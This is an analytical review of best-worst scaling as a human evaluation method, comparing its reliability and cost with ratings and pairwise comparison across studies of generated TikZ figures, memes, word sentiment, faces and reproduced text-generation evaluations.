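On match to the caption, the human figures' most common score was near 1, and CLiMA was the only model whose most common score was above 0. Belouadi and colleagues conclude that CLiMA is the model most likely to produce the best image from a single attempt, but that depends on how often a model's image is picked as best, which the most common score doesn't show. A model with widely spread scores, like GPT-4, can be picked as best most often even if its most common score is low. On similarity to the human figure, the CLiMA version that had seen that figure came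 first, LLaMA was slightly ahead of ordinary CLiMA, and GPT-4 was last.

*DeTikZify* took its 100 test items from TeX Stack Exchange, where people often post a rough sketch with their question and receive the finished figure in an answer. The systems worked from the sketches in one condition and from the finished figures in the other. Six experts judged each condition. There were eleven experts altogether, so at least one person judged both. These are the mean scores:

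| Model | Stops at the first working figure | Keeps trying to improve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeTikZify | -0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4V | 0.09 | -0.16 |

Further work on their outputs helped DeTikZify a great deal and hurt GPT-4V. DeTikZify ran a tree search for ten minutes, writing and rendering many versions and keeping the one that its own image encoder rated most similar to the input. GPT-4V looked at its output and rewrote the code at most four times, which usually took less than ten minutes. In one case it had put a smiley face into a scientific figure, and the rewriting made such details more prominent. The table therefore compares two whole procedures and can't show how GPT-4V would have done with a search like DeTikZify's.

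*TikZero* tested a way to work around the shortage of captioned TikZ programs. The TikZero model learned to turn images into code, and separately learned to turn captions into the internal representation of an image, so it never needed a caption paired with a program. TikZero+ was also trained on such pairs. AutomaTikZ v2, an updated version of the 2023 approach, learned only from pairs, and GPT-4o was the fourth system. Thirteen annotators produced six complete sets of answers for each of the two tasks. The table shows the scores from these answers beside the automatic metrics for the same properties. Higher is better for both.

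| System | BWS, caption | CLIPScore | BWS, image | DreamSim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 31.8 | 0.27 | 56.5 |
| TikZero+ | 0.03 | 24.2 | 0.01 | 56.3 |
| TikZero | -0.25 | 10.1 | -0.02 | 52.8 |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | -0.18 | 15.8 | -0.26 | 50.5 |

On each task, the metrics and the annotators ranked the four systems in the same order. Only the order of the bottom two systems differs between the tasks. On captions, those two systems' scores are 0.07 apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.08 if the annotators' answers were as correlated as in the earlier example with 600 answers. The annotators may therefore have had no real preference between the two.

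Annotator agreement looks as if it improved over the years:

| Study and task | Annotators per tuple | SHR | Implied correlation between two annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belouadi and colleagues, caption | 4 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Belouadi and colleagues, human figure | 4 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| *DeTikZify*, from sketches | 6 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| *DeTikZify*, from finished figures | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
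| *TikZero*, caption | 6 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| *TikZero*, human figure | 6 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

For all six tasks, most of the rise comes from using six annotators instead of four, as the Spearman–Brown estimates in the last column show. A modest difference between tasks remains. In the 2025 study, people agreed more when they compared figures with an image than with a caption, which makes sense because a caption specifies less. The difference within the 2024 study is harder to explain, since annotators answered the same question in both conditions. Perhaps outputs generated from a rough sketch all miss some details, which makes it harder to say which one is closest.

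### Where people and metrics disagreed

The largest disagreement is in *DeTikZify*, over runs that stopped at the first working figure, where the annotators favored GPT-4V by 0.41. To save money, the researchers left GPT-4V's repeated rewriting out of the automatic evaluation, so the finding that rewriting made the figures worse comes only from the BWS scores.

In 2023, annotators did not give GPT-4 as large a lead as it had on CLIPScore, and the disagreement was about text copied from the caption. GPT-4 and Claude 2 copied over 10% of the caption's single words into their output, against about 6.5% for CLiMA and LLaMA. GPT-4 and Claude 2 also repeated phrases of more than five words from the caption, even when prompted not to, which almost never happened in human-made figures or in the output of CLiMA and LLaMA.

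In 75% of GPT-4's wins, its figure had more caption text than the one judged worst, which Belouadi and colleagues interpret as a slight bias towards text. This percentage does not establish a bias on its own, because GPT-4 generally copied more caption text than the other models. Its figure would therefore usually contain more of that text than a rival's even if annotators ignored text. Showing a bias would require comparing the 75% with the same percentage for tuples that GPT-4 did not win.

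In *TikZero*, the researchers tested the metric more directly by scrambling all visible text in the figures and recomputing CLIPScore. They replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. AutomaTikZ v2 fell from 15.8 to 8.0 and TikZero from 10.1 to 7.2, so AutomaTikZ v2's lead shrank from 5.7 points to 0.8. The annotators, who saw the figures with legible text, rated the two systems almost equally.

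Some text belongs in a scientific figure, and human-made figures also lost about half their CLIPScore when the researchers scrambled them. GPT-4o lost slightly more, 58%, which the researchers take as a possible sign that it copies too much. But GPT-4o still had the highest CLIPScore after scrambling, and annotators put it first by a wide margin on both tasks, so copied words can't fully explain its lead.

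### Single outputs and whole systems

Two of the studies measured how well metrics reflect human judgment by correlating them with the BWS scores, both for single outputs and for whole systems.

| Metric | Single outputs | Whole systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore with the caption (2023) | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| CLIPScore with the human figure (2023) | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| LPIPS (2024) | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| DISTS (2024) | 0.32 | 0.64 |
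| DreamSim (2024) | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| SelfSim (2024) | 0.44 | 0.64 |

LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim are neural networks that estimate how similar two images look. SelfSim, the measure that guided DeTikZify's search, calculates similarity with DeTikZify's own image encoder.

Noise in the human scores explains little of the metrics' weak correlations on single outputs. With an SHR of 0.69 to 0.75, a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of about 0.9. The BWS design may explain more. The four scores for a prompt average zero, but a metric such as DreamSim will tend to give all four outputs low scores if the figure is hard to draw. If the researchers pooled all the outputs to compute the correlation, these differences between prompts lowered it, even though the annotators could not express them. If half of a metric's variation lies between prompts, pooling lowers its correlation by about 30%,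 so DreamSim's 0.42 would correspond to roughly 0.6 within prompts. Subtracting the metric's average score for each prompt before computing the correlation would remove the problem.

The correlations in the system column, however, look better than they should because there are so few systems. With four systems and no ties, Spearman's rho can only take values 0.2 apart, and 0.8 means that two neighboring systems have swapped places. With three systems, one swap gives 0.5, which matches the value for CLIPScore and captions if the researchers left out the human-made figures. So each value from 2023 probably comes from one swap.

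The 2024 values are averages over the two input conditions. They are consistent with averaging by Fisher's z-transformation, a standard method that gives extra weight to correlations near 1. Averaging 0.8 and 0.4 this way gives 0.64, the value three of the metrics share. DreamSim's 0.95 would result if it ranked the four systems perfectly in one condition and swapped two adjacent systems in the other, with the perfect correlation of 1 set to 0.99 because the transformation is infinite at 1. The plain average of those two correlations would be 0.9.

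*TikZero* reused the same human judgments to test a new similarity measure, which compares two images patch by patch. The system-level correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.91. By the same arithmetic, 0.91 is consistent with a perfect ranking in one condition and a rho of 0.4 in the other, and a random order of four systems has a 9 in 24 chance of reaching 0.4 or better. On single outputs, the correlation rose from 0.436 to 0.456. This comparison rests on hundreds of figures and is probably the better guide to how much the measure improved.

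### What happens to small gaps

*TikZero* remarks that relative picks can widen small gaps, and GPT-4o and TikZero+ are the clearest example. The gap between them is 3% of the distance between the worst and best systems on DreamSim, but 49% on the BWS scores for image similarity.

By contrast, the gap between TikZero+ and TikZero is 59% of the total distance on DreamSim but only 6% on the BWS scores. The question format might explain this, because picking the best and worst of four outputs leaves the middle two unranked. If every annotator had picked GPT-4o as best and AutomaTikZ v2 as worst, TikZero+ and TikZero would both have scored exactly 0, however different they were. The real picks were more mixed, so this is at most part of the explanation. It's also possible that people don't notice the kind of difference DreamSim found, or that the 100 figures in the human evaluation differ from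 the 1,000 used for the metric.

With four systems, BWS scores are good at showing which ones stand out at the top and bottom, but a small gap between the middle two is weak evidence that they are equally good. Someone who cares about that pair should add a question that compares the two directly.

### Experts and crowdworkers

All three studies relied on experts because the 2023 trial with crowdworkers failed. The crowdworkers' scores had a correlation below 0.1 with the experts' scores. If the crowdworkers had judged figures by the same standard as the experts and agreed with one another as well as the experts did, the correlation should have been about 0.8, and ten crowdworkers per tuple would have given more reliable scores than four experts.

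That was one preliminary trial on one platform, though, and the later studies cited it instead of repeating it. Belouadi and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of expertise, but careless work would produce much the same result, and they don't mention check questions that would tell the two apart. It is also unclear how far the result applies to easier questions, such as which of four drawings looks most like a fifth.

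The experts had similar backgrounds. The 2024 group consisted of one professor or other faculty member, nine PhD students and a research assistant, and the 2025 group of PhD students, research scientists and one faculty member, all from machine learning, language processing or computer vision. They are a sensible choice for judging figures that mostly come from arXiv papers, but their agreement is weak evidence of what a biologist or a schoolteacher would want from a diagram.

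### Ratings again in 2026

*TikZilla*, which Christian Greisinger wrote with Eger, continued this line of work but used ratings from 1 to 5 instead of BWS. Nine experts rated figures once against a text description and once against the original image. A 5 meant the figure needed at most small tweaks before publication, a 3 meant it had one or two major problems but was still usable with corrections, and a 2 meant it no longer meaningfully matched the prompt. The study compared eight models, too many for one tuple, which may be one reason for the change.

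Most models were rated higher against the description than against the image; GPT-5 scored 4.18 and 3.48, respectively. BWS scores can't show this difference because they average zero on every task. The researchers suggest that the descriptions, which a language model wrote, may leave out details of the figure, or that people may judge more strictly when they can see the original.

Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for text and 0.79 for images. These values may overstate agreement somewhat. The plan guaranteed only five figures that several annotators would all rate, so kappa may rest on few cases, and programs that failed to compile automatically received a 1. Kappa also depends on how near misses are counted. In another part of the same study, annotators rated the usefulness of captions from 1 to 5, and kappa was 0.35 when only identical ratings counted as agreement but 0.63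 when close ratings received partial credit.

CLIPScore correlated with these ratings at 0.26, DreamSim at 0.59, and an image encoder that the researchers had retrained on TikZ figures at 0.71. CLIPScore's correlation is about as weak as it was with BWS scores in 2023. DreamSim's is higher than its 0.42 in 2024, possibly because ratings, unlike BWS scores, can be low for all outputs of a difficult prompt, and a metric can reflect this.

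*TikZilla* also shows how quickly the model rankings in these studies went out of date. GPT-4o, the clear winner in 2025, scored about half a point below the small TikZilla models on the five-point scale. TikZero+, the best open system of 2025, produced compilable code for only 61% of the new test descriptions, compared with 98% for a TikZilla model less than a third of its size. GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-4V are even older. The findings about how the annotators and metrics behaved are still useful.

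### Ranking memes within a template

The December 2025 meme study by Li and colleagues applied best and worst picks to images that need no technical knowledge. For five template images, the researchers collected 10 to 15 memes each, all with the same picture and different text. They recruited 100 native English speakers through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each question showed three memes from one template, and the participant picked the most and the least preferred. The picks gave a ranking of the memes within each template. (Elsewhere the paper describes the question as asking for the most and least humorous meme, which is not quite the same thing, since people can prefer a meme because it is clever or relatable.)

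The researchers used the human ranking to check an automatic judge, not to compare meme generators. They had trained models to predict which of two memes people would find funnier, and they compared each model's ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best model, built on a vision-language model called Keye-VL, scored 0.77 or 0.78 on all five templates. With ten memes, a score of 0.78 means that 40 of the 45 pairs were in the same order in both rankings. Before training, the same model had scored between 0.05 and 0.29. Models built on Qwen2.5-VL reached at most 0.56 after training.

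These results are strong if the judge was tested on templates it wasn't trained on. But the paper describes the human rankings as a benchmark for both training and evaluating the judge. If the same five templates were used for both, the high scores partly reflect memorization.

Li and colleagues returned to ratings to compare the meme generators themselves. Thirty people scored a few memes from each system from 0 to 5 for humor, readability, relevance and originality. The top three systems scored 2.83, 2.81 and 2.70 on humor, so close that a different group of raters could easily have changed their order. Best-worst scaling could also have compared the systems, because they can all write text for the same template.

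The researchers found a similar problem when they used an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to give absolute scores. It scored popular human-made memes nearly the same as memes of the same kind with all the text removed. When it instead ranked six versions of a meme side by side, it clearly distinguished the two groups, and its rankings correlated with people's at 0.72.

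## Is it more reliable than absolute ratings, and do its results repeat?

The best-known evidence for BWS over absolute ratings is Kiritchenko and Mohammad's comparison, in which BWS gave more reliable scores for 3,207 words and phrases from the same number of answers. The experiment is careful, but some of the advantage comes from how it counts answers and measures reliability.

### 3,207 terms, judged both ways

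About half the terms were single words. The rest were phrases that combined such words with a negator ("no", "never"), a modal verb ("might", "should") or a degree adverb ("very", "fairly"). The workers were native English speakers in the United States. In the rating task, 20 workers scored each term from -4 to 4, with example words for the two ends and the middle of the scale. BWS collected ten answers to each question, so each method used 64,140 answers, 20 times the number of terms.

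With 10N answers in each half, split-half reliability (SHR) was 0.98 for BWS and 0.95 for ratings. Under the error model behind the Spearman–Brown formula, this means the ratings contained about 2.6 times as much random error as BWS, relative to the real differences between terms. The gap in SHR was widest when each half held 5N answers or fewer, which is all many projects can afford. BWS reached an SHR of 0.95 with 3N answers per half.

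The next table breaks the results down by type of term. The fourth column gives the correlation between the two methods' full scores. The last column, calculated here from the two SHR values, gives the correlation expected if both methods measured the same thing and differed only through random error.

| Terms | SHR, BWS | SHR, ratings | Correlation between methods | Expected correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
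| All 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Phrases with a degree adverb | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Phrases with a negator | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Negative phrases with a negator | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 0.79 | 0.17 | -0.05 | 0.51 |

Ratings were least reliable on the 83 positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong". Their SHR was 0.17, which means that the order from one half of the raters hardly predicted the order from the other half. The SHR for BWS was 0.79. Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that BWS is especially useful for linguistically complex items.

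The last two columns weaken that conclusion. If BWS had measured those 83 phrases well, its scores should have correlated with the ratings at about 0.5, even with such noisy ratings, but the actual correlation was slightly below zero. The methods also agreed less than expected for every other group of terms. Perhaps people treat "nothing wrong" differently when they see it beside other phrases, or perhaps the BWS scores were less reliable than SHR suggests.

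### Was the comparison fair?

One reason to doubt the BWS figure is that SHR in pool designs doesn't account for chance in which terms appear together in a tuple, as described in the section on reliability. Ratings have no equivalent problem.

The luck of which rivals a term meets can have a large effect on its score. Suppose annotators never make mistakes and the terms are spread evenly from most negative to most positive. Both halves would contain identical answers, so SHR would be 1. A term's result in one random 4-tuple is 1, 0 or -1, with a variance of 0.5, of which about 0.27 comes from the term's own position and 0.23 from the rivals it meets. Averaging over eight tuples, as in this study, cuts the second part to about 0.03. Scores from two separately drawn sets of tuples would therefore correlate at only 0.27/(0.27 + 0.03) = 0.90.

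Real annotators make mistakes, so the true figure for this study is uncertain, but an error of this size could eliminate a lead of 0.98 over 0.95. The error would matter most among phrases with similar sentiment, where real differences are small and chance accounts for more of the variation. That fits the pattern in the table but doesn't prove the cause. Kiritchenko and Mohammad published their annotations, so anyone could test this explanation by scoring each term twice from separate tuples.

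The experiment treats one BWS question as the same effort as one rating, but over the whole study workers saw each term 80 times in BWS questions and rated it only 20 times. To reach an SHR of 0.95, BWS needed to show each term 12 times per half, while the rating scale needed 10 ratings. The two methods were therefore about equally reliable when compared by how many times people looked at each term.

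The time people spend probably matters most in practice, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad report no times. By their figures, BWS saves time only if a BWS question takes less than about 3.3 times as long as a rating. *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) offers a rough guide. Four linguists labeled sentences from workplace messages for types of bias, at about 25 seconds per sentence, and reported spending about 60 seconds on each 4-tuple of the same kind of sentence. That ratio of 2.4 would give BWS a modest advantage. But choosing a category differs from giving a rating, and the ratio could easily be different for words or pictures.

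Glenn and colleagues also estimate that BWS takes about 4.5 times as long overall, a figure that *Baby Bear* repeats. The estimate compares labeling each sentence once with answering roughly two BWS questions per sentence, a typical BWS design, so it doesn't show how long each method needs to reach the same reliability.

Workers changed 37% of their repeated ratings, which is good evidence that ratings drift. For 12 of the 90 repeated phrases, the changed ratings moved by at least two points on average. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad report no matching test for BWS, so we can't tell from this result whether BWS picks drift less.

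### Faces

Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) tested both methods over time in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*. They used photographs of faces, so their results are closer to image evaluation. In all three studies, online participants either rated each face from 1 to 9 or answered BWS questions about sets of five or six faces.

The first study asked 389 people to judge the attractiveness of 30 faces using both BWS and ratings. The two sets of scores, averaged over everyone, correlated at 0.99. Each person then ranked six sets of three faces. For all six sets, a person's own BWS scores predicted their rankings better than their ratings did. The researchers acknowledge that ranking three faces is more like a BWS question than like a rating, which could give BWS an unfair advantage.

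The next two studies avoided this problem by having people repeat the same task a few days later. The table shows the average correlation between each person's scores in the two sessions.

| Property judged | People | BWS | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinctiveness | 332 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Trustworthiness | 202 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The distinctiveness study is stronger evidence for BWS than the word study in one respect. Each person saw the faces in different sets in the second session, so chance effects of the grouping lowered the BWS correlation instead of inflating it.

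But each BWS participant saw every face five or six times per session, while raters judged each face once. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts correlations of about 0.69 and 0.77, slightly above the BWS results, if raters score every face twice and average the two ratings. This prediction is optimistic because people remember their first rating and repeat it. Still, 60 ratings might take no longer than 30 BWS questions about five faces each. Burton and colleagues report that a session took about seven minutes, but don't give separate times for the two methods.

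The advantage of BWS is also smaller when scores are averaged over many people. For distinctiveness, scores from groups of eight people had a reliability of 0.70 with BWS and 0.66 with ratings, so about ten raters would match eight BWS participants. With 50 people, the figures were 0.95 and 0.93. This matters for generated outputs because researchers nearly always want a group's verdict.

A 2021 follow-up by some of the same researchers gave mixed results. It compared BWS and ratings in 73 children aged five and six and 72 adults, who judged how trustworthy 30 faces looked. The children's ratings used a five-point scale. Individuals in both age groups were more consistent between sessions with BWS. For group averages, the children's reliability was 0.88 with BWS and 0.81 with ratings, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The adults' averages were significantly more reliable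 with ratings, at 0.98 against 0.95 with BWS. So BWS can make each person more consistent without making the group's scores more reliable.

### Reliable scores and useful scores

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. In the study of 1,040 words used to compare scoring methods in the section on statistical models, researchers checked for this by testing scores against how quickly people recognize words. Recognition speed depends partly on properties such as how pleasant a word is and how early in life people learn it. The researchers compared their BWS scores with published ratings and estimates that other teams had collected.

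BWS did clearly better for the age at which people learn a word. Its scores explained 44% of the variation in recognition times, against 35% for older estimates in which people gave an age. However, neither set was better when compared with tests of when children actually know the words. For arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), BWS scores predicted recognition times weakly, and ratings hardly predicted them at all.

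For pleasantness, by contrast, BWS predicted recognition times better than ratings did when there were one, two or four answers per word. The two methods performed equally well at eight answers, and ratings were slightly better at sixteen. Pleasantness is nearly the same property as the sentiment that Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured, so this is the most direct check on their result. It suggests that BWS helps mainly when there are few answers per word.

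The researchers' explanation for arousal may also apply to generated outputs. "Exciting" can mean several things, and a person who rates words one at a time may switch between meanings. Seeing four words together may push everyone towards the meaning that fits all four. Comparing outputs could do the same for a vague question, such as which figure is clearest, or it might instead push people towards the most visible difference, such as color. The researchers advise against relying on BWS alone, since the response formats seem to capture partly different things.

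### A cheaper substitute

*Baby Bear* (2024) asked whether a simple scale could replace BWS for large collections. Its researchers began by building a more thorough version of BWS, called iterated BWS, to rank Amazon product reviews from most negative to most positive:

1. An annotator sees four reviews and picks the most positive and the most negative. These two become markers.
2. Each later question shows the two markers with two new reviews, and the annotator again picks the most positive and most negative of the four.
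3. The answers sort the reviews into an upper, a middle and a lower group.
4. The procedure starts again within each group. Three rounds give 27 ordered groups.

The researchers then collected ten answers for each of 100 reviews on several scales, including seven labeled options, a slider, and a blank line on which annotators clicked a point. With only one answer per review, the slider came closest to the iterated BWS ranking. It was also the fastest. Averages from the slider and from the seven options both correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' star ratings. *Baby Bear* concludes that researchers can "comfortably rely" on direct ratings as a cheaper, similarly robust method.

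That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which never compared sliders with ordinary BWS at equal cost. The experiment used iterated BWS as the target, though only one worker answered each question and a wrong pick in the first round permanently puts a review in the wrong third. Star ratings are also absolute ratings, so testing against them may favor the scales. But the study shows that ratings can work very well when the property is clear. People know what a positive review looks like, and the range from one star to five is wide.

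The same team also used the slider on 8,000 conversational replies, about three quarters of them written by models. Where several people rated the same reply, the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3. Rating chatbot replies appears to be much harder than rating product reviews. The team didn't try BWS on the replies.

### From words and faces to generated outputs

Most of the evidence for BWS comes from items that people can take in at a glance. In the study of 1,040 words, crowdworkers answered 20 BWS questions in about a minute. Someone comparing four scientific figures with a reference has to check the labels, arrows and layout in each one. If the annotator gets tired or starts to skim, the extra information from each question may be of little use.

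The little evidence on generated text is less favorable to BWS. In a 2019 study of chatbot replies, Santhanam and Shaikh found that judgments of coherence and readability were more reliable with magnitude estimation than with BWS (cited in van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2023, *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*). In magnitude estimation, annotators give each output a number in proportion to a reference item, so they still make comparisons but can also show how large a difference is. A 2022 study led by Braggaar repeated the experiment and got similar results.

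BWS also has less of an advantage in typical figure studies than it had on words. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, different workers rated different terms, so a generous worker raised the scores of only some terms. This problem largely disappears in figure studies, where every annotator usually judges all the systems.

None of the figure and meme studies in the previous section collected both BWS picks and absolute ratings for the same outputs. The case for BWS there rests on analogy, which results for words and faces only partly support. The case is strongest when each output gets few answers and is hard to place on a scale. It is weaker when many people judge each output or when the property is as clear as the sentiment of a review.

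### Repeating a published evaluation

High SHR within a study doesn't guarantee that another team would get the same ranking. ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems, tests this directly. One of its targets was *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Puduppully and Lapata, 2021), which introduced Macro, a model that writes reports of basketball and baseball games from tables of statistics. Macro first plans the order of the paragraphs and then writes the text.

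The paper contains two human evaluations, and only the second used BWS. In the first, crowdworkers counted how many facts in a report the statistics supported or contradicted. In the second, they compared reports for grammar, coherence and conciseness (little repetition). The reports came from Macro, two earlier neural systems (ED+CC and a hierarchical model), a template program that fills numbers into fixed sentences, and human writers. The reports covered 20 games per sport, and three workers compared each pair of reports on each criterion.

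Workers saw only two reports at a time and marked one as best and the other as worst, so this was pairwise comparison with BWS scoring, like the early summary study in the first section. The reproductions test how stable pairwise judgments are, but they can't show how well people handle 4-tuples.

Two laboratories repeated this second evaluation, for basketball only. Van Miltenburg and colleagues did so at Tilburg University, and Arvan and Parde (2023) did so at the University of Illinois Chicago, in *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*. Each laboratory collected 1,800 answers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, using the original forms. The table shows basketball scores averaged over the three criteria and converted to the usual range from -1 to 1.

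| Source of the report | Original | Tilburg | Chicago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human writers | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Macro | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.07 | -0.12 | 0.06 |
| ED+CC | -0.03 | -0.20 | -0.07 |
| Template program | -0.50 | 0.29 | -0.16 |

In Tilburg, the template program went from last place to first on all three criteria, ahead of the human writers. The correlation between the Tilburg and original rankings was slightly negative on each criterion, from -0.05 to -0.21. In Chicago, the order was almost the same as in the original, with a Spearman's rho of 0.83 across all the scores, but the gaps between scores were much smaller.

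The reversal in Tilburg comes entirely from the template program. The other four sources rank in the same order in Tilburg as in the original, though the gap between human writers and Macro is negligible. The relative quality of the neural systems was therefore reproduced better than the headline result suggests. But neither reproduction supports the claim that Macro is better than the earlier systems. Even in the original scores, Macro was level with the hierarchical model on average.

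### Why did the laboratories disagree?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues don't know why their result differs, but they suspect that both their study and the original were too small. They estimate that the design had only a 64% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between systems. Small samples probably explain why the middle systems are hard to separate.

Chance can't explain the change in the template program's conciseness score, though, from -0.37 in the original study to 0.44 in Tilburg. Each system's score on one criterion comes from 240 answers, and if workers clicked at random, it would typically land within about 0.06 of zero. The workers in the two studies must have had different preferences or applied different standards.

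Agreement among workers was also much lower than in the original, which reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. The original paper did not include the exact calculation, and its authors could not supply it. In Tilburg, alpha ranged from 0.04 for grammar to 0.20 for conciseness. In Chicago it was -0.01, no better than chance, and all five conciseness scores were within 0.06 of zero, as expected if everyone had guessed.

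There were other signs of careless work in Tilburg. The researchers expected a question to take about 90 seconds, but the median time was 49 minutes, probably because workers accepted many tasks and left them open. On 15 questions, workers entered a number where the only valid answers were A and B. The form always showed the two reports of a pair in the same order. Workers chose the first somewhat more often, 944 times against 841, but the effect of order was not significant in a statistical model.

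Attention checks may explain part of the difference between the two laboratories' results. Both followed the original procedure of excluding workers from later batches if they judged a template report more coherent than a human one. This check would also exclude workers who sincerely preferred the template reports. The Chicago team ran its study second and barred everyone whom the Tilburg team had already excluded. Its pool therefore contained fewer people who liked the template reports, which would push its ranking towards the original one. The size of this effect is unclear because neither team reports how many workers it excluded on this check.

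The third reproduction helps show whether BWS caused the failure to repeat. Watson and Gkatzia (2023), in *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*, repeated the fact-counting evaluation, which does not compare reports, and its results also failed to repeat. Crowdworkers found an average of 1.5 contradicted facts in the human-written basketball reports, compared with 0.07 in the original. Alpha fell from 0.44 to -0.12 for supported facts and from 0.42 to 0.12 for contradicted ones.

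Watson and Gkatzia then gave a small sample of the reports to 17 colleagues and students. Their alpha was 0.65 for supported facts and 0.56 for contradicted ones, and nobody failed an attention check. The sample was too small to rank the systems, but the improvement suggests that the crowdworkers were a major part of the problem, whatever the question format. This is consistent with the failed crowdworker trial by Belouadi and colleagues.

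## When should it be chosen over ratings or pairwise comparison for images and code?

BWS has not been proven more reliable than ratings or pairwise comparison for generated images or code, so researchers have to choose mainly by cost and by what they want to find out.

### The cost of one study

Take a study with 100 prompts, four systems and six annotators who each judge everything.

| Method | Questions | Questions per annotator | Output views |
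| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BWS with 4-tuples | 600 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Ratings | 2,400 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Pairwise comparison | 3,600 | 600 | 7,200 |

In the 600 BWS questions, annotators make 1,200 picks, a best and a worst output for each question. These picks determine 3,000 of the 3,600 comparisons that annotators make one at a time in the pairwise study. The other 600 are between the two middle outputs in each question, which the picks don't rank. Ratings also put the four outputs in order, with ties, and only ratings record how good each output is.

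Annotators look at 2,400 outputs with either BWS or ratings. BWS uses a quarter as many questions, but annotators have to keep four outputs in mind at once to answer each one.

Simple ratings are quick. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026), annotators answered two yes/no questions about each of roughly 100 images in about 25 minutes, including the instructions, or about 15 seconds per image. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of 18 seconds for rating one image on both realism and match to its caption. At 18 seconds each, 2,400 ratings take 12 hours, so BWS saves time only if each question takes less than 72 seconds.

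In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how annotation time changes when several machine translations appear on the same screen. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0% to 100%, with one to four translations of the same text side by side.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated paragraph | Errors marked per paragraph | Average gap between two annotators' scores |
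| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 |

Showing three translations at once worked best, and adding a fourth slowed annotation slightly. Asked for the largest number they could handle, individual annotators answered 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Some of the saved time may also come from less thorough reading, since annotators marked fewer errors when they saw several translations. The time per marked error fell only from 40.5 seconds to 35.3 with three translations.

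In these timings, four translations together took about three times as long as one alone. If the same held for figures, a BWS question would take about 55 seconds where a rating takes 18, and the BWS study would take about 9 hours instead of 12. That saves a quarter of the time, whereas counting questions alone would predict a saving of three quarters. The real saving could be larger, because picking two outputs is less work than marking errors in all four, or smaller, because crowded diagrams could be harder to keep in mind than paragraphs. Timing twenty questions in each format before the study starts would give a better estimate than these.

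### When BWS fits

BWS is best suited to a paper that introduces a new system and compares it with three existing ones on the same prompts. The goal is a ranking, the four outputs fit on one screen, and the only qualified judges may be a few colleagues with an hour or two to spare. Each output gets few answers in such a study, and BWS also did best with few answers per item in the experiments on words.

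Best-worst scaling also helps when people can see differences but have trouble putting a number on them, as with visual artifacts such as warped hands or melted textures. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, six annotators rated 90 images from 1 to 5 for realism and absence of artifacts. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39, and the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on 62% of the images.

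The researchers got much better agreement by having annotators paint over the faulty regions and scoring each image by the share of its pixels they marked. Alpha rose to 0.82, and the rate of extreme disagreement fell to 0%. The 0% is less impressive than it sounds, because the study counted a disagreement as extreme only if two annotators' scores differed by at least 40% of the scoring range, which here means 40% of the whole image.

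Pixel share is also a poor measure of severity, since a sixth finger takes up very little space. When the researchers used it to compare four models, all four scored between 0.995 and 0.998. They conclude that recent models have nearly closed the gap in artifacts, but the measure may instead be missing small but glaring faults. Region marking shows developers where the faults are, but a BWS question about the most and least distracting artifacts might separate the models better. This is a guess, since the study didn't test any comparative format.

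BWS is convenient for comparing four systems, but it can handle a few more. With eight systems, researchers can show two 4-tuples per prompt and regroup the systems from one prompt to the next. Seven well-chosen groupings place every pair of systems in the same tuple exactly three times. With 100 prompts and six annotators, this takes 1,200 questions, compared with 4,800 ratings or 16,800 pairwise comparisons.

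Any time BWS saves is probably best spent on more prompts. Otani and colleagues found that they needed more than 500 captions to rank the models they compared reliably, and that with fewer, the order easily changed by chance. That result comes from crowdworkers' ratings of photo-like images, so the number won't carry over exactly, but 100 prompts may well be too few to distinguish two systems of similar quality.

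### When ratings are better

Ratings can show whether any of the outputs is good enough, but BWS scores can't. Ratings are especially useful for this if their labels describe what a user would have to do next. On the scale Zouhar and colleagues used, 65–80% means a translation needs light proofreading, and 45–60% means it is usable only after substantial revision. A scale for figures could use the same kind of labels.

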